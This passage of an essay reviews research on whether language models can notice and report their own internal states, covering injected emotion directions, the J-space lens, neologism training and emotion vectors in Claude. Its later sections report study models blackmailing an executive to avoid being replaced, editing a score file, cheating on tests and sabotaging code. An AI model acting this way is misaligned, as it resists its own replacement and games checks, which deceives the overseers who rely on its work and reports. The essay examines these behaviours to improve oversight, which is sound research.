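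In another version of the task, the harmful button was also described as relieving pain, and the alternative did nothing. The same model chose harm 373 times under the pain direction. When Ferrara then asked about its state with the direction still applied, it never named pain or reported a change. The smaller Qwen model reported pain after a harmful choice less often when the direction was applied during the question (6%) than when it had only the text (15%).

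This second version is weaker evidence about pain in particular, because sadness led to harmful choices at least as often in the larger model. The order of the buttons also made a large difference. Under the pain direction, the model chose to delete the user's files in 67% of trials when the harmful button came first and 9% when it came second. Part of the direction's effect is apparently to push the model towards the first option.

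### Closer to alexithymia than to hypocognition

People with alexithymia usually know emotion words but have trouble applying them to themselves. Ferrara's models are similar. He took answers the models had written while steered and showed them to the same models without steering, as someone else's writing. The models recognised pain in 15% to 79% of the answers written at the highest steering strength, so they have the concept and can apply it to text. They are more like the woman who can tell that a quarrel would hurt a friend, but not that she is hurt herself, than like Levy's bereaved man.

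The probe is the counterpart of skin conductance in research on people. The more alexithymia people have, the less closely their ratings of their feelings follow their bodily responses. The self-reports of Ferrara's models hardly follow the injected state. Among the accounts of alexithymia, affective agnosia fits best, because the models have both the signal and the concept but don't connect them.

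The match with alexithymia is incomplete, because people with alexithymia can often tell that something is wrong, whereas Ferrara's models mostly answered that nothing had changed. In that respect the models resemble the person in the blindness version of the claim, except that they have the concept.

If a model trained without accounts of AI misbehaviour failed to report its own cheating, the missing concept might not be the cause, because a model trained with those accounts could fail to report it just as often.

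One of Ferrara's results looks like hypocognition. He trained a reporting adapter on pain, fear, joy and three other directions, then injected states it had never learned to report. Qwen2.5 7B called sadness "pain" every time, and Llama did so in 80% of trials. Pain was the closest of the trained directions to sadness, so the models used the nearest label they had learned to report, much as the Tahitians may have done with "sick". The likeness is limited because the models knew the word "sadness" and had it among their options, but had not been trained to connect this state to it.

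### How far the pain result reaches

"Pain" may be the wrong name for the injected state. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending "I feel:", steering with the pain direction produced words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless", but never a word for physical pain. Unsteered Qwen models often read the steered answers as sad. The experimenters may be making the mistake Fiske warns about by assuming that their own word picks out the state. If the state is closer to worthlessness than to pain, the model would be right not to choose "pain".

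A bad label can't explain most of the failures to report a state. A model that detected an unfamiliar state could have chosen "a non-emotional push" or reported that something had changed, and usually it did neither. Ferrara also let the smaller models describe themselves in their own words, and they still mentioned pain no more often than the text alone would explain.

Trained denial isn't a full explanation either. When the adapter removed it, Qwen2.5 7B stopped answering "nothing" to one of the wordings and instead reported a pattern with no emotional character in at least 90% of trials. It gave this answer even when Ferrara had injected nothing, so the change didn't make its reports more informative.

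Two limits are more serious. First, an experimenter added these states to the models, and a state that arises during ordinary work might connect to a model's self-description in a way that an added direction doesn't. The emotion vectors found in Claude (discussed in a later section) are a more natural case. Second, Ferrara tested only two model families, with at most 32 billion parameters. Lederman and Mahowald's models were 7 to 13 times larger than his largest and detected injections much more often. Opus 4.1 appeared to be best at noticing abstract concepts, especially emotionally charged ones. Ferrara's result shows that a model can carry a state that affects its choices without reporting it, but not that the strongest current models would do the same.

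### Which states a model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) offers an account, based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5, of why a model can report some of its states and not others. Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later.

They call their method the Jacobian lens. At a given layer, they make a very small change to the activity *h* and calculate how it alters the activity in the last layer, at that point in the text and at later points. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts, which leaves a matrix *J* for each layer. The model already has a matrix *U* that turns its last-layer activity into a score for every word. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens combines the two:

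*word scores = U J h*

The lens gives its highest scores to words that the activity tends to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not the model says them in this one. For example, when a model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", "spider" appears in the lens partway through the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activity that these words account for. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the J-space holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity.

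Changing the J-space changes what the model reports. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model answered. When they replaced the soccer pattern with the one for rugby, the model said it had been thinking of rugby. They also ran a version of Lindsey's experiment with patterns from the lens, and the model named the injected concept in most trials, well above his 20%. However, they had already written the start of the model's answer, in which it said it had detected a thought, so the test only measured whether the model could identify the concept, not whether it could detect the injection.

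They then made directions for various concepts without using the lens, and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. But when they used it to replace one concept with another, the new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they used the outside part, scaled to the same size.

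This result follows partly from the method, because the lens selects activity by its effect on words. The effects on reasoning that the model doesn't write out are more informative. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the model's internal activity changed its answer for the number of legs from 8 to 6, although it never wrote the name of either animal.

A model can also use information that its reports don't reflect. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when a French sentence had been inserted into the Spanish text.

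That last ability may help to explain how a model could detect an injected thought without identifying it. If a model can notice an oddity without using the J-space, it might register that something is wrong but be unable to report what it is. However, the oddity in this case was in the text, and an injected thought may work differently.

Overseers could use the J-space to see when a concept of misbehaviour is active and available. Anthropic describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, "manipulation" appeared in the lens. A model in that state has the concept in a form it could put into words, so if it then denied cheating, lack of access would be a poor explanation. In its basic form, however, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token (a word or a piece of a word),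 so it misses many important concepts that take several. Gurnee and colleagues consider it an incomplete picture of what a model can report.

The question also affects what enters the J-space. When the researchers asked for the next word of a story, the model used the past tense correctly, but "past" never appeared in the lens. It did appear when they asked when the events took place. Asking about a state might therefore make it reportable. Ferrara asked about pain directly and got almost no reports of it, perhaps because the pain direction lies mostly outside the J-space and a question can't bring it in. Researchers could test this by splitting the pain direction in the same way, injecting each part at equal strength, and checking whether only the part inside the J-space makes the model name pain.

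## Whether new words or training improve a model's reports about itself

Researchers have run experiments on language models similar to the studies that taught people emotion words. Some add a word to a model's vocabulary and ask the model what the word means. Others train a model to report facts about itself, then check whether its later reports are more accurate.

A gain in accuracy could have several causes. Suppose developers train a model to admit when it has copied an answer out of a test, and it then admits this more often.

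- It may have gained a new concept. If it had no category for this kind of act before, it should now also be better at spotting copied answers in another model's transcripts.
- It may have gained a new route from state to speech. In this case it already had the category, and its activity already distinguished copying from honest work, but this had no effect on what it wrote about itself. Its reports should now follow the activity even when the text gives no clue.
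- It may have learned a habit of answering. If it has learned only that questions about copying call for a confession, it will confess after honest work too.

New words or training would remedy hypocognition only if they gave the model a new concept. If they gave it a new route from its internal states to its reports, that would be more like treating alexithymia. If they only taught it a habit of using certain words, its reports would look better without being more informative.

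### Adding one word to a frozen model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing words, or neologisms, so that each side can refer to the other's. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tried this on Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google:

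1. They added a new word to the model's vocabulary. A model turns each word it reads into a list of numbers, and they started the new word with the numbers of an unrelated one, such as "single".
2. They took ordinary questions, such as how to get promoted, and added a request for an answer of the new kind. They paired each question with an answer that had the quality they wanted, such as flattery, and one that didn't.
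3. They adjusted the new word's numbers to make the flattering answers more probable. The rest of the model stayed frozen.
4. They asked the model what the word meant.
5. They put the resulting definition into the prompt in place of the word and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The score is the share of the gap between the model's ordinary answers and the training examples that the prompt closes:

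*score = (result − ordinary answers) / (training examples − ordinary answers)*

A score of 100% means the answers were as flattering, or as short, as the training examples. The table shows four of the seven concepts and the average for all seven.

| What the word stood for | New word | Full definition | First synonym the model gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
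| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The full definitions worked nearly as well as the words, but this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it looks. Gemma answered a twelve-item questionnaire about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the definition from its answers. The questions also contained the request that Gemma had learned to follow, so its answers may have displayed the behaviour as well as describing it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that this happened with "like", where Gemini may have just inferred the definition from how often Gemma used the word.

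A definition can also have the right effect but describe the word's meaning poorly. The definition of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with random words, misspellings or strings of characters. Those replies would be wrong, which explains the score of 127%, but someone reading the definition would not guess that the word stood for incorrect answers in general.

### Synonyms that only machines share

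Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of the new word for single-sentence answers, and one of its suggestions was "lack". When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer" to various questions, its average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they have the same effect on models as the new word but people see no connection between them.

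The odd phrasing alone doesn't explain the effect, because "record", another suggested synonym for single-sentence answers, did not shorten answers at all. But for some of the other synonyms, Gemma seems to have been defining the word that the new word started out as, enough of which remained after training to affect its answers. For the word that meant short answers, which started out with the numbers for "accurate", Gemma offered "exact", "precise" and "accurate". For the word that meant frequent use of "like", which started out as "single", it offered "solitary", "lone" and "single".

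The method gave more encouraging results on another model. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) trained two new words on Mistral 7B, starting both from the embedding of "general". The model gave "brief" and "succinct" as synonyms for the word that meant short answers, and "childlike" and "simple" for the one that meant answers suited to children. None of these resembles "general", so the model must have drawn on what the words had come to mean.

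Mistral also sometimes invented words when asked what the child-friendly word meant, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to write the new word itself. A listener would learn something useful only from the explanation.

### Whether the concept came before the word

In these experiments, the new word only added another way to ask for behavior the model could already produce. Gemma's original training data contained plenty of flattery, for example, and the model could flatter when asked in English.

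But a concept should also help a model recognise cases. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) ran a pilot on two small Qwen models that separates recognising a trait from producing it. They trained some new words only through requests for an answer with a certain trait, as Hewitt and colleagues had done. They trained others through questions, such as what to call the behaviour in an answer, whether an answer contained it, or which of two answers contained more of it. Then they tested whether the model could use each word to sort new answers by whether they had the trait.

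The words that had appeared only in requests failed in 11 of 12 tests. The words trained through questions passed for every model and trait, although one of 18 runs fell just short on one measure. So a model may be unable to use a word as a name for something, even if the word reliably makes the model produce that thing.

Since the rest of the model was frozen, it could probably already tell the answers apart before training, and the words trained through requests did not make use of that ability. The numbers that represent the new word could hold a little information about the trait, but they can have an effect only through what the model already computes about a text. These results suggest that the model usually had the concept before it had the word.

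Hewitt and colleagues also trained Gemma on a new word for answers that a stronger Gemini model would rate as more probable than a reference answer. This quality has no everyday name and is closer to a concept the model lacked. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when given the new word, compared with 28% when given examples in the prompt. This doesn't show that Gemma could recognise such answers in someone else's writing.

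The method could help settle what data filtering removes. Someone could freeze Tice and colleagues' filtered model and train a new word for reward hacking through questions about transcripts. If the filtered model learned to use the word as well as the unfiltered one did, the filter would have removed a label but left the category largely intact. If it couldn't, that would support the premise that filtering removes the category.

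### Behaviours that the training text never names

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on a behaviour without describing it, then asked the models to describe it. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on open models in three settings. In one, the model learns to prefer a 50% chance of a large reward to a smaller, certain reward. The experimenters then ask it questions such as whether it prefers risk or safety.

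Gemma 2 9B described itself as inclined to take risks in every answer that Bozoukov and colleagues scored. A Qwen model trained to write insecure code gave matching self-descriptions 82% to 85% of the time. In the third setting, a game in which the model had to get another player to say a secret word, the figures ranged from 56% to 72%.

All these models had been trained on text about gambling and insecure software before they were trained on the behaviour, and many of the questions included the words "risk" or "insecure". The experiment therefore can't show what would happen if a model lacked the concept. It does show that a model can apply a concept it has to a tendency nobody has pointed out to it, which the woman with alexithymia can't do when she is hurt.

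It's less clear how the model does this. It may have some access to the tendency, or learning to choose risky options may also have taught it to call itself a risk-taker. Bozoukov and colleagues extracted a single direction for each behavior from the trained models' activity and added it to the original models. With a risk direction, the models described themselves as inclined to risk in every scored answer, and with a code direction, they described themselves as writers of insecure code in 76%. But risk directions made models say they wrote insecure code only 18% to 22% of the time, and code directions made them say they were inclined to risk 10% to 11% of the time.

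So the training didn't give the model a general ability to examine itself. A direction associated with risk may just make "risk" a more likely answer to many kinds of questions. Researchers could check by asking the trained model whether its *user* prefers risk or safety. If it gave the same answer as it gives about itself, its self-description would be mostly a habit of answering "risk".

### Training a model to report how it decides

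*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested reports that are much harder to guess. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini examples of choices by 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a condo. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. The character chose the option with the higher weighted sum of attribute values.

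Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes when choosing a condo, giving ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.5 for height and 0.9 for area scores 40 − 36 = 4. Another, with values of 0.3 and 0.2, scores 24 − 8 = 16, so Macbeth buys it even though it is smaller and has lower ceilings. A model that relied on common sense would get his preferences wrong.

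The weights never appeared in the training examples. Plunkett and colleagues used each model's new choices to estimate the weights it had learned, then asked it in separate conversations how heavily it weighed each attribute. The reported and estimated weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When they asked the original models, which had not learned the characters' preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

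Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best result they know of for people, about 0.80.

The test used characters whose weights the models had not been trained to report, so they hadn't learned these answers by rote. They also didn't need a new concept, because they already had the concepts of a ceiling and of caring about one. The gain could come from a better route between the learned preference and the report, or from learning how to use the answer scale. Plunkett and colleagues say they don't know whether the models introspect.

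The training also helped with 100 new characters whose preferences the models had to supply themselves. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This is useful because most of what an overseer wants to know about a model was not put there by an experimenter. But a model that associates Jean Valjean with poverty might use that general knowledge both to choose cheap cereal for him and to report that price matters. Another model trained on the same books could give an equally good report.

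In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same data, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed as well. A habit learned from the data can't easily explain these results. However, a model might predict its answer by silently working it out, which would not give it access to the reasons behind the answer.

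### Training a model to notice injected concepts

In Lindsey's experiments, even the best models detected and named an injected concept only about 20% of the time. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) tested whether training could raise this rate, using seven open models and 500 concepts. In half of the training examples, they injected a concept and the model had to name it. The rest included prompts that suggested the wrong concept, injections of random noise and runs with no injection.

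The test used 121 concepts that had not appeared in training. After training, Qwen2.5 32B detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9%, and named the right concept in 71.2% of trials. The weakest model, Llama 3 8B, detected 43.3% and named the right concept in 29.1%. In this test, no model reported an injection when there was none.

This is the best evidence so far for a new route, because the models had already learned the 121 concepts but had never been trained to report them. Fonseca Rivera and Africa also found that, in Gemma 2 9B, later layers already transformed injected concepts in a regular way before training. Training then shifted the result towards a direction that triggers a report. Ferrara's trained reporter, by contrast, called sadness "pain", but it had been trained on only six states. A model may need many examples to learn a general rule instead of a short list of labels.

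The skill transferred to new concepts but not to every new way of representing them. The researchers used ten other methods to compute concept vectors and scaled them to the same length. Gemma detected 89% to 96% of the vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training ones, but at most 9% of those that pointed in quite different directions. It had learned to recognise a particular family of injections, which gives little reason to expect it to notice a tendency to cheat that developed during ordinary training.

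Learning to detect steering didn't help the models resist it, either. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered models towards wrong answers to factual questions, and all five models they tested gave the intended wrong answer more often after detection training. For Gemma 2 9B, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13%, but partly recovered when the researchers scaled down the effect of the training. Even without steering, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after the training, up from 1%. These results show that a model can get much better at detecting and identifying a state without getting better at regulating it. They don't show that noticing a state makes it harder to control, because the extra training may have weakened the models' earlier safety training.

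### Reporting a state that no text describes

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report facts they could not have read anywhere. Proprioception is the sense of where one's limbs are, and Geiping studied an equivalent in models whose layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. He asked questions such as which expert the router in layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". In a layer with 256 experts, a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time.

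Training changes the routing, so an answer recorded earlier may no longer be correct. Geiping therefore took the correct answer from the same run in which the model was learning to give it. He also gave less weight to questions whose answers could be predicted from a simple table of words and their usual experts.

The models learned to report their routing, which next words they had given high probability, and how uncertain their predictions had been. They didn't learn to report the leading expert's share of the routing weight. The skill carried over to longer conversations and to questions about the routing used to produce an earlier answer about routing. The main model kept its general abilities.

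This experiment comes closer than the others to teaching a new concept. Before training, the model had no label for "the tokens that expert 40 handles" and no text from which to learn one. It could still learn to report the state, so the lack of a label need not be permanent if someone can supply correct answers. Researchers can look up those answers for routing, but supplying them would be much harder for a misaligned tendency that they haven't identified.

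The model may still have inferred its answers from the text, by learning which expert usually handles a word in a given context. Geiping tested this with cases where the text is identical but tiny rounding differences change which of two nearly tied experts the router ranks first. The model named one of the two, but was no better than chance at picking the right one. When he changed the routing by hand, its reports were mostly better than chance, but not when he replaced the top expert with a random one. The reports therefore seem to follow the actual routing only in part.

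### How a question can change the answer

Even a model that can put its states into words well has a further problem if the question changes the state. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in *Don't Ask* (2026) with eight models of 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes to estimate, from each model's activity, how happy, interested, focused and impulsive it appeared, and recorded 100 ten-turn conversations per model. After every reply, they made a separate copy of the conversation and asked the model there to rate one of these states from 0 to 9.

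The ratings were only weakly related to the model's state before the question. When a probe score was one standard deviation higher during the preceding reply, the rating was 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations higher, depending on the state. For probe scores measured just as the model began its answer, the figure was 0.09 to 0.33.

The copies let the researchers compare the same moment with and without the question. Asking for a rating shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with its value after the user's ordinary next message. Asking about the length of the model's last reply, without mentioning feelings, shifted the score just as much.

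Experiments on affect labelling show that naming a feeling can also change it in people. Martorell and Bianchi cite that work as a parallel, but their control question, which asked about length, had no smaller an effect than the question about emotion, which suggests a different cause. The models may have been responding to the switch from conversation to giving a single number, and a probe trained on full replies might register that switch as a change of mood. Martorell and Bianchi also acknowledge that a probe reading taken as the model starts to answer may partly reflect the rating it is about to give.

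Steering a model along a probe's direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases, so the ratings aren't just a habit. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of the 32 cases. A model's rating of its happiness might, for example, follow the probe for interest more closely than the probe for happiness.

The four ratings tended to rise and fall together, while the four probe scores did not, which looks like low emotional granularity. In larger models, the ratings were more independent of one another, which would count as higher granularity in a person, but they didn't match their own probes any better than in smaller models.

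The largest of these models was small by current standards, and Martorell and Bianchi asked each question in only one wording, so stronger models may do better. But their result matters for training a model to rate its own states, because the trainer has to decide what counts as a correct rating. If the trainer uses probe readings taken after the question, a model could score perfectly by reporting a state that the question produced. The trainer would need to take the readings before the question and include states in the test that the model had never practised rating.

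## Where the comparison between people and language models fails

Babies cry from pain and fright long before they can name either. Levy's argument about Tahiti relies on feelings coming before the words for them. A bereaved man's body and brain respond to his loss whatever language he speaks, and his culture affects how he interprets the response.

A language model learns in a different order. It starts from text, so anything it has that resembles an emotion comes from the same source as its concept of that emotion. The argument about filtered models depends on the assumption that a tendency remains when the concept for it is removed, which is reasonable for a grieving man but may be false for a model.

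### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best evidence on this point comes from Anthropic. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotion vectors, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts. They worked with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

1. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless".
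2. They had the model write one-paragraph stories about characters with each emotion, 12 for each of 100 topics, such as a tenant who receives an eviction notice. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, thoughts and circumstances.
3. They recorded the model's activity on each story, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged it for each emotion and subtracted the average across emotions.
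4. They removed the main patterns of variation that they found in emotionally neutral conversations, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The resulting vectors respond to situations as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user says he feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose from 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000, activity along the "terrified" vector rose, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

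They then steered the model along these vectors during two tests of misbehaviour. The first tests whether the model, playing an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company, will blackmail an executive. Alex learns from the company's emails that the executive is having an affair and is in charge of replacing Alex with another AI system soon. (The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognises the test too often to blackmail anyone.) In the second test, the model must write a program that adds up a list of numbers faster than an honest program can. It can pass by checking a few numbers, assuming the rest are evenly spaced, and applying a formula.

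The table shows how often the model misbehaved. The steering strength was 0.05, so the added vector was 5% as large as the model's typical activity.

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time with the strongest steering away from "desperate" and about 70% of the time with the strongest steering towards it. General disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the effects of steering, because steering towards either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less common.

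The emotion vectors seem to come largely from pretraining on text. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after its assistant training and found similar patterns of activity across the vectors, with a correlation of 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. They used the same vectors for both versions, assuming the vectors had kept their meaning.

### Removing a concept may remove the state

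Representing desperation helps a language model predict what a desperate character will do next. If the same representation later makes the model itself more likely to cheat, then it is both the model's concept of desperation and part of the cause of the cheating. If developers could remove every desperate person from the training text, the model would have no reason to form the representation, so it would lack both the concept and the added tendency to cheat. It would be like someone who has never been desperate, rather than someone who is desperate and doesn't know it.

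This is the most important difference from Levy's case, because it casts doubt on the idea that filtering leaves a state in place and hides it from the model. Constructionists would say something similar about the Tahitian, who they think turns an unpleasant feeling into sickness instead of sadness. But he still has the unpleasant feeling, and it isn't clear that a model without the concept would have anything left to misname.

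The steering results don't prove the argument. Sofroniew and colleagues reduced the activity of the desperation concept in a model that had it, but nobody has trained a model without the concept to see whether that model cheats less. Some cheating remained even when they steered strongly away from desperation, and they say that emotion vectors are certainly not the only cause of these behaviours.

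It also matters which concept a developer removes. Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI systems but not text about desperate people, so their model could still have learned about desperation from a novel about a gambler. If it formed a similar emotion vector, it would keep that push towards cheating and lose only some of the categories for describing what it had done, which is the combination the hypocognition argument needs.

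Removing a concept removes the state it describes only if the concept helps produce that state. The concept of a misbehaving AI might help produce misbehavior, since a model that predicts that AI systems will deceive people may deceive people itself. The filtered model's lower rate of misaligned choices fits this idea, but the evidence is limited to written questions.

Removing the concept of desperation from a model might make it cheat less, but would also make the model worse in other ways. Claude uses the same desperation vector when it reads a message from someone who has lost his job and is about to lose his home, so a model without it might not understand why he is writing.

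### Tendencies that reward training produces

Some tendencies can develop without a concept of them. Sofroniew and colleagues mention classic cases in which programs trained by reward found shortcuts that their designers had not intended. Such a program can be trained without any text and has no concept of cheating, so its designers could not have prevented the shortcuts by withholding that concept.

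Reward training can have the same effect on a language model. If programs that return stored answers pass the tests, training makes the model more likely to write them, and the model never has to classify what it is doing as cheating. The original argument still holds in this case, because filtering would remove a category that the model could have used to describe the tendency, but the reward would still produce the tendency.

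Real cases may be mixed. Sofroniew and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models that learned to exploit flawed scoring in programming tasks went on to cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage research code. The scoring flaws can explain the cheating, but they don't directly reward sabotage. The models may have connected their cheating with a broader idea of how a bad AI behaves, which then affected what they did. If so, a filtered model might learn to exploit the scoring just as readily but be less likely to go on to sabotage. It would understand its cheating less well, and it would have less misbehaviour to report.

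Researchers could test this by giving a filtered and an unfiltered model the same reward training on flawed tests. They would need to compare how often each model cheats before comparing how each describes its cheating. If the filtered model cheated just as much but described it less accurately, that would support the hypocognition argument. If it hardly cheated, the concept it lacked probably helped cause the cheating in the unfiltered model.

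### Cheating without visible desperation

One result from the steering experiments looks like evidence of a hidden state. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered the model away from "calm", its reasoning on the list task became agitated, with "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they steered it towards "desperate", it cheated just as often, but its reasoning showed no clear sign of emotion. It wrote that most of the test lists were evenly spaced and that a formula would be faster. Anthropic says in its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), that this unemotional reasoning appeared in some cases. In the blackmail test, steering towards "desperate" did make the reasoning frantic.

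The composed transcripts show only what the model expressed. A surgeon can work steadily through a crisis and still say she is terrified if a colleague asks. Nobody asked the model about its state while it was working on the list, so its silence doesn't show that it couldn't have reported that state. To test whether it could, researchers would have to ask it directly, with controls like those Ferrara used for injected pain.

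The study's work on preferences comes closer to self-report. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, and rated each activity on a scale like the one used for chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. The model's stated preferences therefore depended on the emotion vectors. But the steering may simply have made an activity look better or worse, and a stated preference is not a report of bliss or hostility.

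In both transcripts, the model had the concept of cheating and used much the same trick, but it called the trick cheating only when it was agitated. Although there is only one example of each kind, this suggests that whether a model applies a concept to its own conduct can depend on its state at the time.

### No body to sense

People with no word for a feeling can still notice its effects on their bodies. Levy's informants said "sick" or "tired" because they felt heavy and had no energy, and a woman with alexithymia may notice a tight chest without knowing that she feels hurt. A language model has no heart rate or hormones, so the interoceptive account of alexithymia doesn't directly apply to it.

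This makes the blindness version of the claim more plausible for models than for people. The man who feels "strange" at least knows that something has changed, while a model without the relevant concept might have no such signal.

Even without a body, a model could still have other clues to its internal states. A model that keeps failing a test can read the failure messages. In Claude, activity along the "desperate" vector rose as attempts failed and fell once a cheating program had passed. The "surprised" vector became active when a user mentioned an attached contract but had attached nothing. Experiments with injected concepts suggest that a model may also be able to detect that its own activity is unusual. But researchers have less reason to expect these signals to reach a model's reports than to expect bodily signals to reach a person's, because a person can hardly ignore a pounding heart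 and a model may have no equivalent.

### More words than it can use accurately

Language models have plenty of concepts and words. They more often go wrong by giving a fluent report that doesn't depend on anything inside them. Sofroniew and colleagues mention that Claude Sonnet 3.7 once claimed to be wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When asked how it had added two numbers, Claude Haiku described carrying the one, as children learn at school, but its internal activity showed a quite different method.

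In the second example, the model had learned a good description of how people add and gave it as an account of its own method. More text about arithmetic would probably not have helped. An overseer who worries only about missing concepts would look for gaps and odd wording in a model's reports and find nothing wrong with this one.

A filtered model could likewise fluently call its cheating "optimisation". The Tahitian's word "sick" was at least a little vague, whereas a model could give a wrong answer with paragraphs of convincing detail.

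### Whose emotion a vector represents

When an English speaker says that a man is sad and doesn't know it, the sadness is clearly the man's, but it is much less clear whose emotion an emotion vector represents. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" vector first became strongly active when the model read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. It was also active later, while the model, as Alex, planned the blackmail.

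Sofroniew and colleagues studied dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. The model used nearly the same vectors for the current speaker's emotions whether the speaker was the person or the assistant, and a different set for the emotions of whoever was not speaking. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" made little difference. The researchers found no vectors reserved for the assistant.

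These states also don't last the way moods do. Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The emotion vectors mostly follow the emotion that matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues tried to train a probe to detect a character's lasting emotion even when the character wasn't expressing it. The probe did well on dialogues like those it was trained on, picking the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the type of dialogue. But in ordinary documents, it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content, so the researchers did not trust it.

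All this weakens the assumption that the model has a continuing state it can notice and report as its own. When a tester waits until after the task to ask whether the model was desperate, any such state may no longer be active.

Still, a model can use its activity on earlier parts of a text. When a story mentions two people with different emotions and later returns to one of them, the model's representation of that person's emotion becomes active again. A model could perhaps recover the assistant's earlier emotion in the same way. A tendency such as cheating on impossible tests lies in the model's parameters, which are the same in every conversation, so it doesn't have to be active all the time.

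### Philosophical objections to model introspection

The philosopher Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that language models don't introspect, even if their reports are accurate. One of her objections is that there is nobody there to introspect. A conversation with a chatbot consists of many separate computations, perhaps on machines in different places, connected by a written record that the model rereads each time. She thinks this falls well short of the psychological continuity that makes someone the same person from one day to the next. A model's account of its feelings would then be like a fictional character's diary, which can be full of self-examination although the character never examined anything.

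Zakharova accepts that some people will find this requirement too demanding, since a subject that existed only for a moment might still introspect. Her next objection doesn't depend on a lasting subject. A person who feels hungry can be wrong about whether the feeling is really hunger, but it makes no sense for them to wonder whether the hunger is someone else's. Philosophers call this immunity to error through misidentification. Zakharova argues that models lack it, and her main example is an experiment by Comșa and Shanahan.

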